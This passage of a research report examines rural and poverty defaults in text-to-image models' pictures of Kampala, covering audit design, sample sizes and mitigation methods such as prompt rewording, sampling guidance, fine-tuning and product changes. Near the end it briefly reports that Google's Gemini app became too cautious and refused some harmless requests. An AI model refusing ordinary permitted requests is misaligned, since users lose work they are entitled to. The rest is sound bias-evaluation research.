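### Rating the pictures

Raters should answer separate questions about rural and poverty cues. Dirt roads need their own question because they are ambiguous and shouldn't decide either result. The auditor should write down in advance which combination of answers makes a scene "rural".

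Some pictures, especially close-ups of a person, won't show enough of the setting to judge. Raters need a "can't tell" option, and the report should give the share of pictures that received it. Counting these pictures as urban would hide a rural default, and leaving them out without saying so would make the result look more certain than it is.

Raters shouldn't see the prompts during this stage, because they may look harder for signs of the countryside if they know that a prompt named Kampala, and may overlook them if they know that it named Uganda. The auditor should shuffle the pictures from all five prompts together, and wait until this stage is over to show residents of Kampala the prompt and ask whether the scene could plausibly be in their city.

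At least two people should rate each picture independently, so that the auditor can report how often they agree. A vision-language model could rate a larger set, but people would have to check a sample of its answers. Small error rates can create a default that isn't there:

reported rural share = true share × hit rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

The hit rate is the proportion of rural scenes that the model labels rural, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion of urban scenes that it labels rural. Suppose these are 85% and 15%, roughly in line with the 85% accuracy that *GeoDiv* found for questions about backgrounds. Even if every picture of Kampala were urban, the model would label 15% of them rural. If it labeled 29% rural, the true share would be 20%. An auditor who has measured both rates can correct for these errors.

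### Building the reference set

The audit also needs real photographs of Kampala, Tororo and Uganda as a whole. Street-level pictures suit this purpose because a mapping company takes them along whole roads, not only at places that visitors find interesting. They work well for streets and the fronts of houses, but they don't show kitchens.

An auditor's choice of locations will affect the result. Huang and colleagues retrieved ten pictures using the central coordinates of each city. For Kampala, this could make the real city look more built-up than it is. Zhao and colleagues used a global dataset of settlements that separates urban centres from towns, and drew about 80% of their locations from urban centres. They also grouped the pictures by appearance before sampling, so that a few common street types wouldn't dominate. Grouping helps when the goal is variety, but an auditor who wants to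 know how common each type of street is should skip it.

A better plan for Kampala would be to decide whether to include the suburbs, then choose random locations weighted by population. The same rule should apply to Uganda as a whole, because locations spread evenly over the map would be almost entirely rural and would make a rural default look more accurate than it is.

Raters should see the real photographs mixed in with the generated ones. If they are too quick to call a scene rural, they will probably do so for both sets, so the difference between the two rates will be more reliable than either rate alone. The real photographs would also show how many scenes in Kampala have dirt roads more directly than any census table can.

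### How many images are enough?

Even if all three of the original Kampala images were rural, which the paper doesn't confirm, they would show only that the true share of rural scenes is probably above 37%, using a one-sided 95% limit. At a true share of 37%, the chance of three rural images in a row is 0.37³, or about 5%. The model could therefore still show a city more often than a village.

The same calculation gives the limit for longer runs:

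| Independent images, all rural | True share is probably above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 30 | 90% |

If the Gemini app did reuse earlier results, the limit for the three Kampala images could be close to 5%, which would be almost uninformative.

Comparing two prompts takes many more images. Suppose that 60% of a model's pictures for Uganda are rural and 40% of those for Kampala are. The usual formula for the number of images per prompt is:

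n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and m is their average. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 60% and 40%, the answer is 97 images per prompt. Other differences need very different numbers:

| Rural share for Uganda | Rural share for Kampala | Images needed per prompt |
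|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 23 |
| 60% | 40% | 97 |
| 60% | 50% | 388 |

An auditor could detect a large effect of the city's name with a few dozen images, but would need hundreds to detect a small one. Finding no difference with only 30 images per prompt would be weak evidence that the name has no effect.

The full audit makes several comparisons, and each adds a chance of a false alarm. If it compares Kampala with each of the other four prompts, a common correction divides the 5% risk by four, which raises the number of images needed per prompt from 97 to 138. Generating 150 would cover this and leave a few spare for unclear pictures. It would also be enough for the diversity scores, which Basu and colleagues found stable with 100 to 150 images. Five prompts for three subjects would then take 2,250 images per model. A smaller test of the original claim, with only "a person in Uganda" and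 "a person in Kampala", would need 194 images.

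## What changes the default?

Researchers have tried to change how models depict places by rewording the prompt, steering the sampling, retraining the model and changing the product built around it. They tested these methods on countries, cultures or world regions, and none of the tests measured whether pictures of a capital became more urban. *AI's Blind Spots*, the study of American state capitals, leaves such tests to future work.

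### Rewording the prompt

A small change in a prompt's grammar can alter the background of the picture. In *Decomposed evaluations of geographic disparities in text-to-image models*, Sureddy, Padalia and colleagues (2024) adapted the *DIG In* method to score objects and backgrounds separately. Software first traces the outline of the object, such as a car. A network then converts either the object or its surroundings into numbers, which the researchers compare with those for the same part of real photographs.

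Researchers applied a method called Decomposed-DIG to an older diffusion model, LDM 1.5, using prompts that named a world region. The backgrounds generated for Southeast Asia were twice as varied as those for Africa, which rarely included buildings or paved streets. The researchers then replaced prompts such as "bag in Europe" with "European bag". In the worst-scoring region, usually Africa or West Asia, background variety rose from 0.28 to 0.42, a gain of 52%. Average variety across regions rose by 20%, while average background realism fell by 3%.

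The likely reason is that "in Africa" calls for African surroundings, while "African" describes the bag. Many of the new backgrounds were plainer and more neutral.

This doesn't much help a user who has already typed "a house in Kampala". "A Ugandan house" drops the capital, and "a Kampala house" might only produce less distinctive surroundings, such as a blank wall, when the user wants to see the city. Adding more place names is also risky, because Hall and colleagues found that geographic information made some models worse at drawing the requested object.

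Basu and colleagues tried a more direct change as an application of *GeoDiv*. They wrote prompts for India that named different levels of affluence, and generated more images for the levels that had been rare. For example, if 60% of the original pictures had scored 2 for affluence and 10% had scored 4, they would have requested six times as many pictures at level 4 as at level 2. People in India then rated both sets:

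| Model | Affluence diversity, original prompts | Affluence diversity, balanced prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.52 | 0.88 |

By *GeoDiv*'s formula, Stable Diffusion 2.1 went from the equivalent of 3.2 equally common levels of affluence to 4.8, out of a possible 5. The models could evidently draw a much wider range of Indian scenes than they did by default. However, the test covered only India, and it aimed for an even spread of affluence rather than a realistic one.

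Someone who wants a city could use the same approach and describe it, for instance as "a house on a busy paved street in central Kampala". That should work if the model can draw such a street but doesn't do so by default. It may fail where the association is very strong, as it did in 2022 when Bianchi and colleagues asked a model for an image of an African man's mansion and got a hut.

*Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) gives more recent evidence of this problem. It defines exoticism as exaggerating certain features of a culture at the expense of accuracy. To measure it, the researchers used Stable Diffusion XL to generate people from 16 countries doing everyday things, such as cooking, shopping or playing tennis. They then scored how similar each set of pictures was to pictures of "a person"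 from the same country. A score near 1 means that adding the activity barely changed the picture.

The average score was 0.40 for the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, and 0.74 for the 13 countries of the Global South. Papua New Guinea scored 0.88, and its images showed people shirtless and in face paint whether they were cooking or on a flight. Extra words in a prompt therefore seem to change the picture least for the countries with the strongest defaults. Sometimes the model ignored a detail. When the prompt specified caps, Americans wore them, but Indigenous Americans still wore feathered headgear.

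The gap between the averages is large, but the scores are hard to interpret precisely. Ghosh and colleagues attribute high scores to unchanging clothes. However, they compared whole pictures, so an unchanging background would raise the scores too. The sample size is also unclear, because the main text reports 25 images per prompt and the appendix says each prompt was run twice.

Even a successful prompt doesn't change the default, so the next person who asks for "a house in Kampala" will get the same kind of image as before.

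### Steering the sampling

Developers can change how a model generates images without changing the prompt or retraining the model. *Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance* (Askari Hemmat, Hall and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, which steers each new image away from earlier ones and towards real photographs.

The method relies on the Vendi Score (VS), which estimates how many distinct images a set effectively contains. A network first rates the similarity of every pair of images, and the score is calculated from the resulting table:

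VS = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

The λs are the eigenvalues of the table once each entry is divided by the number of images. For two images with similarity s, they are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The score is 1 for two identical images, about 1.75 for two with a similarity of 0.5, and 2 for two that are completely dissimilar.

While the model is removing noise, the method estimates what the finished picture will look like and adjusts the next step:

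adjusted step = usual step + α × ∇VS(picture, earlier images) − β × ∇VS(picture, real photographs)

The symbol ∇ is the direction in which the score rises fastest. The first adjustment makes the picture less like the earlier generated images, which the system keeps in a memory bank. The second has a minus sign, so it makes the picture more like the real examples. The researchers used two photographs of each object and gave them twice the weight of the earlier images.

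They tested the method on a diffusion model with prompts that named an object and a world region. The table gives precision (realism), recall (variety) and F1, which combines the two and is high only if both are. The reference set is GeoDE:

| Steering | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.413 | 0.337 | 0.364 | 0.322 |
| Away from earlier images only | 0.349 | 0.470 | 0.399 | 0.356 |
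| Towards real photographs only | 0.431 | 0.464 | 0.446 | 0.427 |
| Both | 0.424 | 0.493 | 0.455 | 0.444 |

The full method raised F1 by 25% on average and by 38% in Africa, the worst-performing region. Most of the gain came from the real photographs. Without them, the images were more varied but less realistic, with odd shapes and colours and sudden changes of style, such as black-and-white film. With Dollar Street as the reference set, average F1 rose less, from 0.448 to 0.497.

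The photographs probably didn't teach the model what Africa looks like, because examples chosen from the region in the prompt worked about as well as examples from anywhere, except for a 5% gain in recall in the worst region. African cars and cooking pots did look less dilapidated, but some objects also filled more of the frame, which can hide a misleading background without correcting it.

For Kampala, a developer could use photographs of ordinary streets in the city as the examples. Nobody appears to have tried this.

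Newer models still need additional methods to produce varied images. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, found that images generated from the same prompt by FLUX.1-schnell and a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL differed surprisingly little, and they restored variety by adjusting the starting noise. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) compared several methods on FLUX.1-dev. Of the existing methods, generating a large pool of images and selecting a subset gave the most varied results but was extremely slow. The paper's own method also increased variety and took about as long as ordinary generation.

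These methods have no information about which kind of variety is right, so a model that draws villages for Kampala could produce more varied villages and still not show the city.

### Retraining on local pictures

Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen pictures, changes the default for every user. In *CRAFT* (2025), Vasilev, Arkhipkin and colleagues fine-tuned the image generator Kandinsky 3.1 on Russian culture. They listed about 8,000 people, objects and works of art, and searched the web in Russian for pictures of them. Training on the unfiltered results worked badly, so people selected the pictures by hand. Human raters then found that the retrained model represented Russian culture better.

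Captions needed the same care. An automatic captioner described "New Moscow", a well-known Soviet painting, as a busy street with a woman in a car, while a human caption named the painter and the title.

Using the selection rules to depict a city would be risky, though. Reviewers rejected any scene whose general appearance didn't suggest Russian culture. A similar rule for Uganda might keep a thatched hut and discard an ordinary street of concrete shops in Kampala, because the shops could be in many countries.

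*Fanar 2.0* (2026), which describes an Arabic AI system from Qatar, shows how local training can change an image generator's defaults. The system's developers fine-tuned FLUX.1-schnell and tested it on 1,000 prompts about Qatari, Arab and Islamic life, with Gemini as the judge. The score for cultural compliance rose from 78.9 to 85.5 out of 100. OpenAI's ChatGPT, a strong general-purpose product, did almost as well, scoring 85.2.

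The developers describe it as an improvement that images of Arab settings now more reliably show men wearing the *thobe*, a long robe, and the *ghutra*, a headdress. That may well be right for Doha, but it would be a poor default for Beirut or Tunis. Alsudais treated much the same pattern as a sign of stereotyping.

*Diffusion Models Through a Global Lens* (2025) points out that places with few available pictures are harder to fix this way. *SCoFT* (2024) warns that a model trained on a small collection of pictures may reproduce those pictures. To avoid this, it used the original model's pictures as negative examples, so that training moved the model towards the verified photographs and away from its previous default.

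Further training can also reduce variety. *DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when developers train a model to earn high automatic scores, its pictures tend to converge on similar faces and camera angles. The paper's modified training method preserved more variety at similar quality.

Some developers build a generator for one country from the start. Ghosh and colleagues present Kalaido.ai, an Indian product that accepts prompts in English and 17 Indian languages, as an example of how this can help. Their evidence is six pictures, all of which they judged to be free of exoticism. Three show an Indian man, two at home and one on a hike, and the other three show an Indian woman cooking, on a flight, and playing football.

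The researchers calculated no similarity scores for Kalaido.ai, so its results can't be compared with Stable Diffusion XL's score of 0.70 for India. They also don't say how many pictures they generated or how they chose these six. The comparison covers people and activities in a country, not whether a named city looks urban. It shows that Kalaido.ai can make pictures like these, but local training data is only one possible reason.

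### Changing the product

Switching off prompt revision would have mixed results. In the experiment by Urman and colleagues, the deserts that revision had added to images of Australia disappeared without it, but unpaved ground returned in images of India. Showing users the revised prompt would at least let them delete a village they hadn't asked for, though there seems to be no published test of whether they would notice it.

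Revising a prompt can also improve accuracy when the aim is to add correct detail. *Culture-TRIP* (2025) had language models repeatedly refine prompts about objects from underrepresented cultures. In a test, 66 people in eight countries rated the resulting images 18.84% higher for cultural alignment than the baseline images. Describing a little-known object is a different task from choosing a setting for a house, so the gain may not carry over to cities.

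A product could instead ask the user what to show. In a survey of 143 regular users, *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (2024) found that 60% were at least occasionally frustrated by a generator's wrong assumptions, and 83% by having to keep revising their prompts. The survey shows that users want help, but it doesn't show that questions change the default. Questions also help only users who know the answer. A resident of Kampala could specify a paved street or a crowded one, but someone who has never been there might choose a village scene.

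Showing several pictures at once helps if the default is only moderately strong. If half of a model's pictures of Kampala show a village, a set of four independent pictures has a 94% chance of including at least one city scene. If 95% show a village, the chance is only 19%.

A product could also generate extra pictures and discard the bad ones. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) trained automatic scorers for this purpose with three disability organisations, two of them in Kenya. A representative of each community rated generated images, with a target of 300. The scorers agreed with the communities' ratings significantly better than standard measures did, and also worked as filters. The scorer was unreliable for one community that supplied fewer ratings.

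This is a promising way to avoid scorers that reward stereotypes, and it has been tried with African communities. But each scorer reflects one representative's ratings, and the study was about disability, not cities. A filter also can't help if the model never draws a city.

### When a correction goes too far

In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini app from generating pictures of people, three weeks after launching the feature. Users had found that it produced racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the app to show a range of people but hadn't accounted for prompts that clearly ruled out a range. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

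Such corrections can depend on small differences in wording. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) found that DALL·E 3 added "diverse" to the prompt "a group of rich people" but not to "rich people". Even with the addition, slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed a range of skin tones.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how asking for diversity affects accuracy. They requested pictures of people in historical events and checked which of seven racial groups appeared. DALL·E 3 was accurate about 64.9% of the time with a plain prompt and 56.6% when the prompt also asked for diverse racial groups. Accuracy rose to 68.6% when a language model first looked up the event on Wikipedia and added the relevant facts to the prompt, which still asked for diversity.

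A correction for places could fail the way Gemini's did. An instruction to show both towns and villages would suit "a house in Uganda", but it would also add villages to "a house in Kampala", which should show a city. Looking up the place first might prevent this, as it did for historical events, but this hasn't been tested for cities.

Making every scene look prosperous, as FLUX.1 did with Nigerian houses, is another overcorrection. A developer who tracked only the average affluence score would count it as a success.
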